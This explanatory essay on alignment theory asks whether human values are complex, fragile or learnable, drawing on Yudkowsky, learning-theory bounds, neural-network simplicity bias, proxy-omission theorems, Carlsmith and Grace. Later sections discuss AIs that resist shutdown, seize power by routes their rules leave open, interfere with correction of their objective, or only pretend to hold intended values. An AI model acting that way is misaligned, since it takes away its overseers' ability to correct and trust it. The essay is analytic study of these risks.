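# Are human values complex and fragile, or only hard for some learners?

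## What it means for values to be complex, fragile or learnable

Human values are the things people care about, such as comfort, friendship, fairness and finding things out. AI alignment is the field that tries to build AI systems whose aims fit those values. One of its oldest arguments is that this is hard even if nobody tries to build a hostile machine, because human values contain too much detail for anyone to write down, and a system with a small part of that detail wrong could bring about a future worth almost nothing. Critics answer that nobody has to write values down if a machine can learn them, and that children routinely learn them.

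People use the same slogans for three different claims. Values may be complex, meaning that a full description of them takes many bits. They may be fragile, meaning that a small error in the description destroys most of the outcome's value. Or they may be hard to learn, meaning that a learner needs a great deal of data to acquire them. None of these claims implies either of the others, as household objects can show.

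A holiday photograph takes up millions of bits, but a few thousand wrong pixels do it little harm, so it is complex without being fragile. A safe's four-digit combination is fragile without being complex, since it holds only about 13 bits and one wrong digit keeps the door shut. Neither property determines how much data a learner needs, because that also depends on what kind of data the learner gets and what it already knows. Someone who is told the combination learns it from one message, while someone who can only turn the dial and see whether the door opens may need thousands of tries. A phone that already stores a street map of Paris can display the whole map after its owner types one word.

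Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays gave the argument its usual form, also distinguishes complexity from fragility in *Complexity of value*, an encyclopedia entry last updated in 2016. He supposes that an exact specification of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes. An AI with only 950 of those bytes might produce 0% of the value instead of 95%. For example, it might understand everything about a life well lived except that someone conscious has to be living it.

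That seems right about consciousness, but whether it is right in general depends on how the parts of value combine. If the worth of a future were the sum of a thousand separate goods of equal size, a system that neglected fifty of them would still deliver 95% of it. If worth were a product, a single factor of zero would make the whole future worthless. So a claim of fragility means little unless it specifies the kind of error and how the system acts on its values. Deleting 50 random bytes from most programs, for example, will just make them crash, which is far less harmful than losing a valuable future. A system that proposes plans to people who can refuse them also has less opportunity to do harm than one that acts alone.

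### Four meanings of "human values"

The phrase "human values" also has several meanings, which a slice of cake at a birthday party can illustrate. Liking sweetness is an innate drive, a reward that the genome builds in. An adult guest who picks lemon over chocolate, and takes a small slice because dinner is at seven, is acting on adult preferences. If the guest thinks it wrong to take the slice that a late child was counting on, that is a moral judgement. A considered ideal is what the guest would want about sugar, fairness and parties after learning all the relevant facts and thinking them through, and the guest may never have formed it.

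These probably differ in size, and they certainly differ in the data available about them. What people do gives evidence of their preferences. Moral judgements are easy to collect, since people state them all the time. There is almost no data on considered ideals, because no data set can contain the conclusions of reflection that nobody has done yet. A learner might therefore do well on one of the four and badly on another.

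The usual intuitive argument that human values are complex mixes drives, moral values and ideals. Yudkowsky borrows it from the philosopher William Frankena, who listed things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life, pleasure, truth, beauty, friendship, just distribution, harmony in one's own life, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Pleasure is close to a drive, just distribution is a moral matter, and harmony looks like an ideal.

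Yudkowsky argues that the things people value do not reduce to one another. Freedom often makes people happier, so a weak system that pursued only happiness might promote freedom along the way. A powerful one would use a more effective route and create a vast number of brains set to maximum happiness, with no freedom. Anyone who dislikes that result values freedom as more than a means to happiness. This is a good argument that people value several distinct things, but it does not establish how many bits each contains. Yudkowsky also concedes that nobody can settle the matter for certain without a well-specified metaethics, an account of what makes something right or valuable.

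### Counting bits

Kolmogorov complexity is the standard way to make "many bits" exact. For a computer or programming language U, the complexity K_U(x) of an object x is the length of the shortest program that makes U print a description of x. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity. A record of a million coin tosses almost always has a complexity of about a million bits, since usually no program much shorter than the record itself can print it.

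The length of a program depends on the language, of course. The invariance theorem limits how much. For any two general-purpose languages U and V there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

This holds because a programmer can write an emulator for V in U, and every V program then runs in U with the emulator attached. The constant is roughly the length of the emulator (or of the longer one, if the emulators for the two directions differ), and it does not depend on x. Müller, a mathematician in Berlin, makes the usual comment that this weak kind of machine independence is good enough for many applications if the strings are long enough.

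Human values, though, are one finite object, not a series of ever longer strings. If they take 8,000 bits in one language and c is 10,000 bits, the theorem allows them to take anything from almost nothing to 18,000 bits in the other. Changing the language can even change which of two objects is more complex. *In defense of epicycles*, by the psychologist Ansgar Endress (2023), gives a small example. In a language with both addition and multiplication built in, a program that multiplies can be as short as one that adds. If only addition is built in, the multiplying program is longer because the programmer has to construct multiplication first. At the extreme, for any finite string, someone can design a general-purpose computer that prints it when given the input 0.

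Using a computer with human values built in is cheating if the question is whether engineers could write those values down, because the engineers would have had to put them there. It is much less of a cheat if the question is about a learner with a history, because what a brain has built in is a matter of fact, and the constant would reflect that fact.

Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. A short program for x proves that x is simple, but no general method can verify that a complexity is large. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) credits this result to the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. The case for complex values therefore has to be indirect. Yudkowsky argues from counting that fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes. (The true fraction is far smaller,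 below 1 in 2^79.) But his count covers all possible strings, and human values were not picked from them at random. Goldblum and colleagues find that real data sets, unlike random ones, compress heavily. The long record of failed reductions, such as Jeremy Bentham's attempt to reduce all value to pleasure, seems better evidence for complex values than the counting argument.

Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time. Yudkowsky admits that a tiny program might pick out human values by re-running entire evolutionary histories until one produced something like humanity. Such a program would be useless, so Yudkowsky ties the claim to workable and morally acceptable methods of building AI, which makes it a claim more about engineering than about shortest programs.

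### What a world model leaves to specify

Absolute complexity is also the wrong measure for a learner that already knows things. Let W be the learner's world model, meaning what it has learned about how the world is, and let V be a description of human values. The conditional complexity K(V|W) is the length of the shortest program that prints V when given W as input. It can be much smaller than the absolute complexity K(V), and it cannot exceed K(V) by more than a small constant, because a program can ignore its input.

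Yudkowsky describes an imaginary exchange in which somebody tries to explain worthwhile happiness to an AI. The AI suggests a universe full of tiny reward-counting algorithms, then a brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person in a simulated world whose friends are not real. Each correction requires a lot of information if the AI has no concept of a friend. If its world model already contains friends, hallucinations and the difference between them, the correction only has to indicate which concept is meant. If the world model leaves about a million equally plausible candidates, 20 bits are enough to pick one out, since 2^20 is a little over a million.

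Picking out V within W still takes additional information. A rich model of people contains many things that resemble values: what people do, what they say they want, what they praise in others, and what they would approve of with more time to think. Nothing in W marks one of these as V. Running time also matters, since a W that consisted only of the positions of atoms might determine a great deal about people but be useless for finding V because the search would take too long. A system can also have an excellent description of human values in its world model while pursuing a different goal.

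It would be unfair to read Yudkowsky as denying all this, because the thesis concerns an AI that has to be complete as it stands, with no further look at human beings. It explicitly sets aside indirect methods such as learning values from data. A commenter on Arbital's *Complexity of value*, a copy of the same entry with comments, doubted that complexity matters much for that case. The commenter argued that even if everyone were certain of wanting only as much diamond as possible, people would still not be ready to commit irrevocably to one concrete specification of that wish. Yudkowsky replied that it matters a lot whether the difficulty is confined to humanity's long-term destiny or also affects requests like painting all the cars pink without covering the galaxies in pink cars.

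### Why every learner needs a bias

Whether a learner can learn values depends partly on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over another when both fit the data. Every learner needs such a bias to generalise beyond the examples it has seen.

If questions have seven yes-or-no features, there are 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, and any assignment of "yes" or "no" to all of them is a possible rule. After a learner has seen the right answers for 64 inputs, about 2 × 10^19 rules still fit those answers but differ on the other 64. For any unseen input, exactly half of those rules give the answer "yes". A learner that treats them all alike can therefore only guess, and a learner that favours some of them gains accuracy if some rules are true and loses exactly as much if others are. Under the no-free-lunch theorem for learning, which David Wolpert proved in 1996, every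 learner scores 50% on unseen inputs when its score is averaged over all possible ways of labelling the inputs. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this set-up in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using a learner that picked at random among the rules fitting its 64 examples, and it did no better than chance on the other 64.

So "it learned that from the data" is never a complete explanation, for a child or for a machine. The theorem doesn't settle how specific the bias has to be. Goldblum and colleagues think people are mistaken when they cite it, as they often do, to show that each problem needs a specially tailored learner. The theorem averages equally over all labellings, and nearly all of those are patternless noise that no short program could produce. Real problems share a lot of structure, so one general preference for simple rules can work for many subjects.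 If they are right, a learner of human values needs some bias, but not necessarily one made for human values.

### How many examples suffice

One way to write down an inductive bias is a prior: a weight P(h) for each rule h, fixed before the learner sees any data, with all the weights adding up to at most 1. Learning theory then gives a bound on how much data is enough. Suppose the learner finds a rule h that fits all m of its examples, and it wants to be sure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that h is wrong on no more than a fraction ε of new cases. It suffices that

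m ≥ (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / ε.

The proof starts with a rule h that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases. Its chance of fitting m independent examples is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). When m satisfies the bound, this chance is at most δ times P(h). The weights P(h) add up to at most 1, so the chance that any such rule fits all the examples is at most δ.

With ε and δ both at 0.05, a learner needs about 340 examples to learn a rule to which its prior gives a weight of 2^−20, and about 2,830 if the weight is 2^−200. Each halving of the weight adds about 14 examples. The rule could be the same in both cases, and the two learners could differ only in the prior weight they gave it.

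The prior need not be true. McAllester, who developed a family of such bounds, assumes no relation between the prior and the process that generates the data. The textbook chapter *Machine Learning* states the version in which a rule's weight comes from the number of bits needed to write it down, and notes that people who use different description languages can all apply it.

This bound gives what is sufficient, which may be more than is necessary. In *Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, Langford constructs problems on which nobody could improve such a bound much, but also notes that other information about a problem can improve it greatly. A long description makes it harder to be sure that a rule's fit was not an accident, but it doesn't make the rule bad.

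For Yudkowsky's 1,000 bytes, with no world model to help and a weight of 2^−8,000, the formula gives about 111,000 examples, which is not many for a machine. Length alone, at least on this scale, is not a reason to worry about learning values.

The meaning of ε should worry them, because the guarantee is only an average over new cases of the same kind as the training cases. A rule can be right 95% of the time and wrong on exactly the cases that matter most. Yudkowsky raises a version of this problem when he argues that the labelled data may not contain the distinctions needed to settle the last 50 bytes. If every example of a good life in the data has a conscious person in it, then a rule that requires consciousness and a rule that does not will fit equally well. More examples of the same sort will not separate them, so only the learner's bias can determine which rule it learns.

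### What neural networks find simple

Neural networks have a bias, and researchers have measured some of it. Goldblum and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early large language model, number sequences generated by arithmetic formulas of different lengths. The probability the model gave a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula, most strongly in the larger versions of the model. An untrained GPT-2 model with random weights produced simple repeating sequences far more often than chance would. The researchers also turned rows from tables of data, such as airline delays, into small images and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks generalised well, although the images had no spatial structure to exploit.

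Mingard and colleagues went further and changed the bias while keeping the data fixed. On the seven-feature problem, they set a network's weights at random a hundred million times and counted how often each rule came up. Because Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed, they used a compression measure instead. With ordinary settings, the probability of a rule of complexity K fell off roughly as 2^−K. The number of rules of complexity K grows as 2^K, so the two nearly cancel, and complicated rules don't dominate even though they far outnumber simple ones.

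They then increased the spread of the random weights, which weakens the preference for simplicity. The simplest rules were still about 10^25 times more likely than the average rule, but after training to a perfect fit on the same 64 examples, these networks generalised much worse than the earlier ones when the true rule was simple. Both kinds of network did badly when the true rule was very complex. Networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits and on small colour photographs behaved similarly.

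*Neural Redshift*, by Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, traces the bias towards simplicity to particular components rather than to neural networks as such. One of these components is the ReLU activation function, which turns negative inputs into zero. Networks with other activation functions can be biased towards complicated functions instead, and sometimes this helps. In one task, the inputs were lists of whole numbers, and the label depended on the remainder after dividing their sum by 10, by 7 or by 4. The ReLU networks could fit the training data perfectly in all three versions but generalised only in the easiest one. Some of the other networks, after tuning, learned all three. The rule takes one line of Python but is hard for a standard network to learn, which demonstrates in practice that a network's description language differs from Python.

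A bias towards simple rules can also mislead a learner in a way that bears on values. Teney and colleagues trained networks on pictures of digits next to a band of colour, with labels that matched both the digit and the colour. The networks with the strongest simplicity bias relied on the colour, while those with a moderate bias were best at reading the digits. If a supervisor's approval and real benefit to the supervisor always went together in training, a learner might settle on approval for much the same reason. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to hard problems because they may rely on shortcuts. Mingard and colleagues also acknowledge shortcuts, but consider them secondary to the question of why networks generalise at all.

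It is unclear how far any of this applies to the systems people now use. Most of the experiments by Teney and colleagues and by Mingard and colleagues used small networks, and Mingard and colleagues suspect that much of the recent progress in large models comes from biases that training adds to the initial one. A language model trained on much of the internet also brings a very different prior to a set of moral examples than the same network had when its parameters were random. The bound above depends on the weight the model gives a rule just before it is shown those examples.

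Endress's main argument is that people have their own biases, and that formal simplicity is a poor guide to them. The evidence comes mostly from experiments on learning and perception. Animals readily learn to connect a taste with later sickness, or a sound with pain, but find it very hard or impossible to connect a taste with pain or a sound with sickness, though the association is computationally the same in every case. People notice that a figure is symmetric more easily than that it consists of two identical copies side by side, though symmetry takes the extra step of flipping the copy. Seven-month-old babies pick up the pattern in invented words like "ledidi" and "wijeje" and recognise it in new ones, but adults who hear triplets of words that follow an equally simple pattern, noun-noun-verb or verb-verb-noun, cannot tell afterwards whether new triplets fit.

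Endress concludes that what people find easy depends on the operations they start with, and that without a full list of those operations, nobody can formally work out which of two things is easier for a person to learn. No such list exists for repetition patterns, let alone for fairness or friendship. The number of bits needed to write human values in a programming language is therefore weak evidence about how hard they are for a child to learn.

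## The civilisation without boredom and the claim that value is fragile

Yudkowsky's best-known case for fragility is a thought experiment in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He imagines a mind with nearly all of human morality, including the standards people use to revise their morals, but without boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. The mind finds the single experience that scores highest and replays it until the end of time. Elsewhere Yudkowsky tells the same story about a whole civilisation. An AI takes the stars apart for raw material and builds a universe full of minds that keep reliving the most exciting moment possible, which people would be glad to have once.

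Yudkowsky then removes other values in the same way. A mind might know exactly which feelings people enjoy most, but not care whether the feelings are about anything real. It would feel that it had made a great discovery or helped a friend when it had done neither. Another mind might value everything except subjective experience, and make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. He is less sure of this last case because he does not know whether such a mind is possible.

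Yudkowsky concludes that losing any one of several values would leave the future worth nothing, though he does not think this of every value. He also argues, more broadly, that any future not shaped by goals that inherit human morals reliably and in detail will contain almost nothing of worth. Three examples cannot establish this broader claim, and he admits that a full defence would need about three quarters of the blog posts he had written by then.

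The thesis is compatible with an unfamiliar future. Yudkowsky would welcome a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures he could not share, and he expects one if things go right. But he thinks this will happen only if something with the power to shape the future wants it to.

Even a very intelligent mind without boredom would choose endless repetition, because it judges its plans by the values it has, and by those values repetition is the best plan. It has no more reason to add boredom to its goals than a chess program has to start caring about its opponent's feelings. The loss of boredom would also be permanent, because nothing left with the power to restore it would want to.

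Yudkowsky uses evolution to explain why human values have so many separate parts. Natural selection favours only inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes, including the copies its relatives carry. As he points out in *Thou Art Godshatter*, an earlier essay on the same site, a mind that cared only about this fitness is possible in principle. It would eat because food helps it to reproduce, and it would have no interest in contraception. But nobody had the concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, and early brains could not connect a meal in autumn with offspring the following summer. Genes that made sweet food taste good got the same result without that reasoning. Animals also evolved rewards for mating, building nests, helping siblings and forming alliances. When brains that could plan ahead appeared, they planned how to get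 the rewards they already had, so selection for a single criterion had produced many separate desires, which Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire".

If this is right, we should expect human values to be numerous, and a different process would probably produce a different set. This does not mean that every shard is essential, since people could presumably lose the taste for sugar and be only slightly worse off.

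### Would boredom come back by itself?

Critics object that boredom is not peculiar to humans. Any agent that wants to achieve something must divide its effort between using the best method it knows and looking for better ones, and an agent stuck in a loop will miss the better ones. There is some support for this in psychology, where *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* hypothesises that human boredom is an adaptive signal for managing this trade-off. On this view, an AI that builds spaceships would need something like boredom, and would develop it without anyone programming it in.

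Yudkowsky answers that efficient exploration comes to an end. Suppose an agent has a million evenings to fill and 1,000 ways to spend one, and a single try reveals exactly how good each way is. It should try each way once and then spend the remaining 999,000 evenings on the best one, because any further variety would lower its score. An agent that valued variety for its own sake, and not only as a means of finding the best way to spend an evening, would go on varying. The psychological hypothesis fits this distinction quite well, since it holds that information-seeking may have acquired a value of its own, independent of immediate reward, because it matters so much for long-term reward.

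The critics can answer that the real world, unlike a list of 1,000 evenings, may never run out of useful problems in mathematics and engineering, so an AI might never stop exploring. But this would keep its research varied, not necessarily the lives it creates. An AI could look for better ways to power its civilisation for ever while everyone in it relived the same moment. Capable agents probably do develop some exploring behaviour unprompted, but it doesn't follow that they would prefer varied lives.

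A different objection seems harder to answer. In the essay *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that a fair number of people, including several of his friends, don't object to repeating the best experience for ever, or to having wonderful experiences in a machine cut off from reality. He also leaves open whether a universe full of bliss would be worth next to nothing. If it would be worth something, losing boredom would be a serious loss but not a total one.

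### Products, sums and the largest mistake

Whether one missing value ruins everything depends partly on whether worth is more like a sum of its parts or a product, in which a single zero makes the whole zero. The thought experiments about boredom and consciousness appeal to people for whom worth is more like a product, at least for those two factors.

Even a product can withstand small reductions in its factors. If ten factors all start at 1 and one falls to 0.9, the product also falls to 0.9. If all ten fall to 0.9, the product falls to about 0.35. But if one falls close to zero, so does the product. This can happen to a value that an optimiser leaves out altogether, because the optimiser has no reason to devote any resources to it.

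A short calculation gives the other side of the matter. Let u(x) be the true worth of an option x, and let v(x) be the score that an AI's utility function gives it. Suppose v is never wrong by more than ε about any option the AI can reach. Let a be the option that is truly best and b the one the AI picks because it has the highest score. Then

u(b) ≥ v(b) − ε ≥ v(a) − ε ≥ u(a) − 2ε.

The first and last steps hold because u and v differ by at most ε, and the middle step holds because b has the highest score. So the AI loses at most 2ε by optimising the wrong function, however hard it optimises. The loss can reach 2ε: if a is worth 100 and b is worth 98, an error of 1 on each can give both a score of 99, and the AI may then choose b. If a system acts repeatedly, the limit is 2ε per step.

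So a catastrophe requires a large error about some outcome the AI can bring about. To lose 90 points on a scale of 100, the AI must be wrong by at least 45 points about either the best option or the option it picks. The mind without boredom makes such an error, because it gives endless repetition a top score, while Yudkowsky puts it near zero. Its values differ from human ones by one item in a long list, but its utility function is wrong about that future by nearly the whole scale. "Slightly wrong" can mean that the values differ in only a few items or that the utility function's scores are only a little off, and the bound depends only on the error in the scores.

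Nobody has a way to guarantee a small ε everywhere. The bound from learning theory limits how often a learned rule is wrong on cases like those in training, but not how badly wrong it is. Suppose a utility function is exactly right about 999,999 options and gives the highest score to one terrible option. Its average error is tiny, and someone who picked options at random would almost never come across the mistake, but an optimiser would pick the terrible option every time.

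### Leaving something out

When an AI's objective omits something people care about, the error can become very large. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when this must happen. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps increasing it towards the highest value it can reach.

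They illustrate the model with a site that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. A ranking's worth is the sum of its scores on these four attributes. Because attention and space are limited, the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, since well-being in particular is extremely hard to measure. The best possible ranking scores 5 on each attribute, for a total of 20. Suppose the site starts with 2 for revenue, 4 for engagement and about 6.3 for each of the other two, a total of 18.6. As the system optimises its proxy, the total typically rises at first, because revenue and engagement were too low. It then falls, and the system ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and 0 for the other two, a total of 14.1.

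That loss is real but far from total. It stays moderate because the system gains nothing under this constraint by pushing well-being below zero. An error in the weights would do far less harm. If the proxy included all four attributes but gave revenue 10% too much weight, the ranking that scored highest on the proxy would still be worth about 19.98 out of 20.

The main theorem covers worse cases, and it has two conditions. The first is compactness, which means that for any level of worth, the states that are feasible and at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or bad. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. If both hold, pursuing any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes worth below any given level. This is true regardless of which attributes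 the proxy includes or which algorithm the robot uses.

The proof counts a feasible state as acceptable if its worth is at least some given level, and starts from the acceptable state that the proxy scores highest. From there, the robot can lower an omitted attribute a little further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This raises the proxy's score, so the highest attainable score must lie outside the set of acceptable states. A robot that keeps raising the score will leave that set.

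The harm from neglecting one good depends on how low that good can fall. Let worth be −e^(−p) − e^(−q), where p is income and q is health, and suppose p + q cannot exceed zero. At p = q = 0, worth is −2. A robot that cares only about income will trade health for it. After one unit of trade worth is about −3.1, after five it is about −148, and after ten it is below −22,000. If health cannot fall below −1, worth falls no lower than about −3.1. Adding goods together instead of multiplying them, as this formula does, therefore gives no protection if a neglected good can get bad enough.

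The theorem does not cover an objective that includes everything but gets the proportions slightly wrong. It also assumes that the objective stays the same and that the robot never stops. When they drop these assumptions, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that every gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain if the robot has to leave the omitted attributes exactly as they are. This requirement is hard to meet in practice because the list of omitted attributes is long and partly unknown.

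Alternatively, the person can give the robot a new proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this does not help, because a robot might destroy a great deal of one thing for a tiny gain in another, and the only safe course is to switch it off at once. But if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, a proxy made of the attributes the person currently cares about most, relative to the resources they use, guarantees an improvement near the current state. The person can repeat this until the most important attributes all matter equally. The method works only if the robot never interferes with the person's ability to change its objective.

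### Sensitive to what?

The same gap in an objective can therefore do unlimited harm or none, depending on how the robot acts on the objective and who can correct it. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, made this point central to his review of a post by Katja Grace that compared values with learned faces. He thinks the two sides argue past each other because fragility is a measure of sensitivity. It measures how much better or worse the outcome becomes when the motives of whoever is in control are altered, given a starting point and the process by which motives lead to outcomes.

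How fragile value is depends heavily on the dynamics. If a utility function is right about 999,999 options but gives its highest score to a terrible one, a maximiser is certain to choose the terrible option. A quantiliser, which picks at random from, for example, the top 1% of options, chooses it once in 10,000 times. The dynamics also include society. Turner suggests that value would have been less fragile to mistakes in training recommender systems if they had arrived in a society that already managed the effects of machine learning well.

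Turner reads the 2009 thesis as saying that something, possibly humanity itself, has to push the future towards what people value. On this reading, the thesis isn't specifically about AI. Getting from "nobody is aiming at human values" to "almost nothing of worth" takes a further premise, for instance that a decent world uses resources that agents with most other goals would use differently. A forecast about AI needs yet another premise. If AI systems only gradually become a large part of the world and people can still modify them, a lot depends on whether people correct errors faster than the systems gain influence.

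John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, agreed with much of this but thought it wrongly centred on the dynamics and lacked a measure of distance between values. Calling one set of values "slightly" different from another assumes a way of measuring how far apart they are. Descriptions that seem close to a person may be far apart in a neural network's internal representation, or the reverse, and a difference that is small for the network may be disastrous for a person. So the useful question is under which distance measures human values are fragile. The relevant measure depends on the scenario. If one AI rapidly takes over, it is based on what that AI treats as similar. In an economy of AI-run companies, outcomes with similar profits may count as similar.

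Wentworth offered a toy model. Near the best possible state of the world, worth falls away roughly as a quadratic function, and its curvature may be steep in some directions and shallow in others. Take two directions, x and y, with

u = −(100x² + 0.01y²).

The best point is x = y = 0. A shift of 0.5 along x lowers the value by 100 × 0.25 = 25. The same shift along y lowers it by 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, which is 10,000 times less. A shift along y would have to be 50 units to lose as much as the half-unit shift along x. The AI therefore needs precise values if its options differ along x, but rough values are good enough if they differ only along y.

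The same function also shows why the choice of distance matters. If X = 10x and Y = 0.1y, then u = −(X² + Y²), and a shift of 0.5 from the optimum in either X or Y lowers u by 0.25. Only the units have changed. A learner's small errors will be harmless if its representation spreads out the differences people care about, as X does. They will be harmful if it squeezes those differences together, and nothing about them will look unusual to the learner.

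Wentworth warned that the model has many problems. The most obvious is that a quadratic approximation holds only near the best point, and a universe that replays one moment for ever is far from it. Turner accepted Wentworth's formulation as basically what the review had meant, and the two positions seem compatible. One can ask which changes to a utility function leave its best reachable state nearly as good by the true standard, and the answer depends on the dynamics because they determine which states are reachable. Turner was not sure there were good theorems to find about this.

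### Are people fragile to one another?

A theorem about omissions does not explain why slightly wrong values should generally lead somewhere worthless. Carlsmith considers "extremal Goodhart" the closest thing to a formal argument for that. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it, and the extremal version concerns cases far from the familiar ones. For example, sweetness is a fair guide to calories among wild fruits, but some of the sweetest things on sale today are artificial sweeteners with hardly any calories.

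The argument is that a slightly wrong utility function may track true worth closely over the options anyone has considered, but a powerful optimiser searches a vastly larger set of options, over which the two may no longer be related. If they aren't, a top score is no evidence of true worth, and the best guess is that the chosen future is as good as a random arrangement of matter and energy, which is presumably not very good. Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is airtight, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the relation breaks down.

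He also notices that the argument applies to people as well as machines, and to any difference in values, however small. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They agree about most practical matters and often have similar friends and habits of thought. But given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Classical utilitarians could also disagree among themselves about which kind of bliss is best. Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that nobody can trust anyone else with the future, or even trust their own future self, since reading a moving book could change their values.

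Carlsmith rejects that conclusion and thinks that many people would do far better with the future than a machine that wants only paperclips. One way to block the conclusion is to suppose that people's considered ideals would converge if they all reflected enough, but he regards this as a convenient hypothesis that nobody has properly defended. Another is to suppose that selfish desires are satisfied at some point and leave room for generous ones, but then engineers might be able to build AIs whose desires can be satisfied too. AIs differ from people much more than people differ from one another, which is a good reason to worry more about AIs. But this makes fragility a matter of degree, which the original argument did not.

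The economist Robin Hanson raised a similar complaint in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, his review on the blog Overcoming Bias of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Hanson argued that their reasoning would condemn any descendants, including human ones, whose values change through selection or training. A commenter replied that most ways of banging iron together do not make an engine, and random changes to an engine's blueprint will ruin it, but knowledgeable engineers can change the design without ruining it. In the same way, the commenter argued, beings who love fun can deliberately create others who love fun.

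The analogy does answer the charge that every change is fatal. But it leaves open whether training an AI is more like careful engineering or random changes to the blueprint. Hanson suspects that a mind's training lets us predict at least something about what it will later want.

### Errors that instruction-following can survive

Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, takes a different route. He grants that if an AI pursues long-term outcomes as hard as it can and its values are not exactly right, the result will be roughly worthless to people. But he denies that anyone needs to build such an AI. He wants AIs that follow instructions safely, which above all means that they reject options like resisting shutdown or seizing power. (He wrote this shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, and stressed that he was speaking only for himself.)

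How accurate an AI's concepts need to be depends on what it does with them. Recognising cats in unfamiliar photographs is much easier than producing the most cat-like image possible. A somewhat odd concept of a cat can be good enough for recognition but fail badly at producing that image, because searching for the highest-rated image favours whatever the concept overrates. Carlsmith thinks refusing dangerous actions is more like recognition. An honest person rules out lies and then chooses among the remaining actions on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action possible.

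He imagines two AIs, one that refuses to lie because it cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", an alien concept that matched honesty in every test but differs from it in some other cases. The second AI is harder to predict, but if honesty keeps the first AI safe, schmonesty may do the same for the second, provided the two concepts agree in the situations that matter. People also disagree about what counts as a lie in far-fetched cases, and they trust one another's honesty anyway.

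In terms of the 2ε bound, a filter still fails if it is badly wrong about an action the AI wants to take. Carlsmith discusses this as the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. An AI that won't lie may find a way to seize power without lying, and if it has many routes to power, forbidding a few of them achieves little. It is also hard to decide how much weight to give a prohibition. If the weight is too light, the AI's ambitions will outweigh it, and if it is too heavy, the AI may become too cautious to be useful. People will also want some AIs to pursue long-term goals on instruction, such as making money over ten years, which gives those AIs a reason to look for gaps in their own rules. So Carlsmith argues that safe instruction-following tolerates more error than unlimited optimisation, but he doesn't claim that it is easy. He adds that he has seen arguments for the fragility of value but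 no similar arguments for the fragility of obedience. Such an argument would have to show that slightly different decision rules that produce identical behaviour in training probably lead to a catastrophic grab for power.

Yudkowsky and Soares no longer rely much on the example of a mind that lacks only boredom. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says that current technology is too crude to produce an AI whose values come that close to ours. He expects a few terms of the AI's utility function to come out roughly right on the training data, but the things that best satisfy those terms to lie far outside that data, rather than an AI that cares about love and novelty but not music. In their book, they predict that a mature AI's preferences will be complicated, practically impossible to foresee and very unlikely to match human ones, however people train it. According to Carlsmith,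 they agree that an AI that accepts correction is the better target for now, but they expect attempts to build one to fail too.

They argue that a superintelligence would meet extreme cases all the time, in reply to the observation that today's AIs mostly behave well and are strange only in such cases. In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, part of the online supplement to the book, they compare this with food. Almost everything people eat in a technological civilisation is extreme by the standards of their ancestors, and a superintelligence would likewise invent options that nobody has ever had. They also argue that the best solution to a problem tends to lie at an extreme, and quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that an optimiser will often push any variable its objective ignores to an extreme value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem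 relies on the same mechanism.

Carlsmith finds this scenario plausible but not inevitable. Developers could make an AI more capable only in settings where it has no dangerous options, then test it thoroughly before giving it more freedom. That way, the AI need not become much more intelligent at the same time as it first gains dangerous options. He puts most of his hope in AIs of intermediate ability, whose options people can still restrict and whose work could help make later systems safe. Although he disagrees with the book, he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien motives to turn down power, and he wants people to use earlier systems to help find an alternative.

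## Faces learned from photographs and values learned from examples

In Yudkowsky's thought experiments, a value such as boredom is missing entirely. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that training would produce errors of that kind. She takes the examples to mean that removing one component completely destroys value, which implies little about smaller errors. Human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face. A child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, and an adult describing one in writing may forget the nostrils, but a network trained on photographs rarely makes either mistake.

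Her evidence was This Person Does Not Exist, a website of computer-generated portraits. Almost none of the faces had obvious flaws, though she once saw one made of neon green goo. She thinks leaving out boredom is likewise a mistake someone makes when writing down values from memory, which was closer to the plan in 2009 than it is now.

Grace doesn't expect an AI to learn human values exactly, but people's values differ too, and she suspects the error would be small enough. She thinks it could be larger if the AI learns from too few examples, which more data can remedy. It could be any size if training accidentally produces a system that only pretends to have the intended values.

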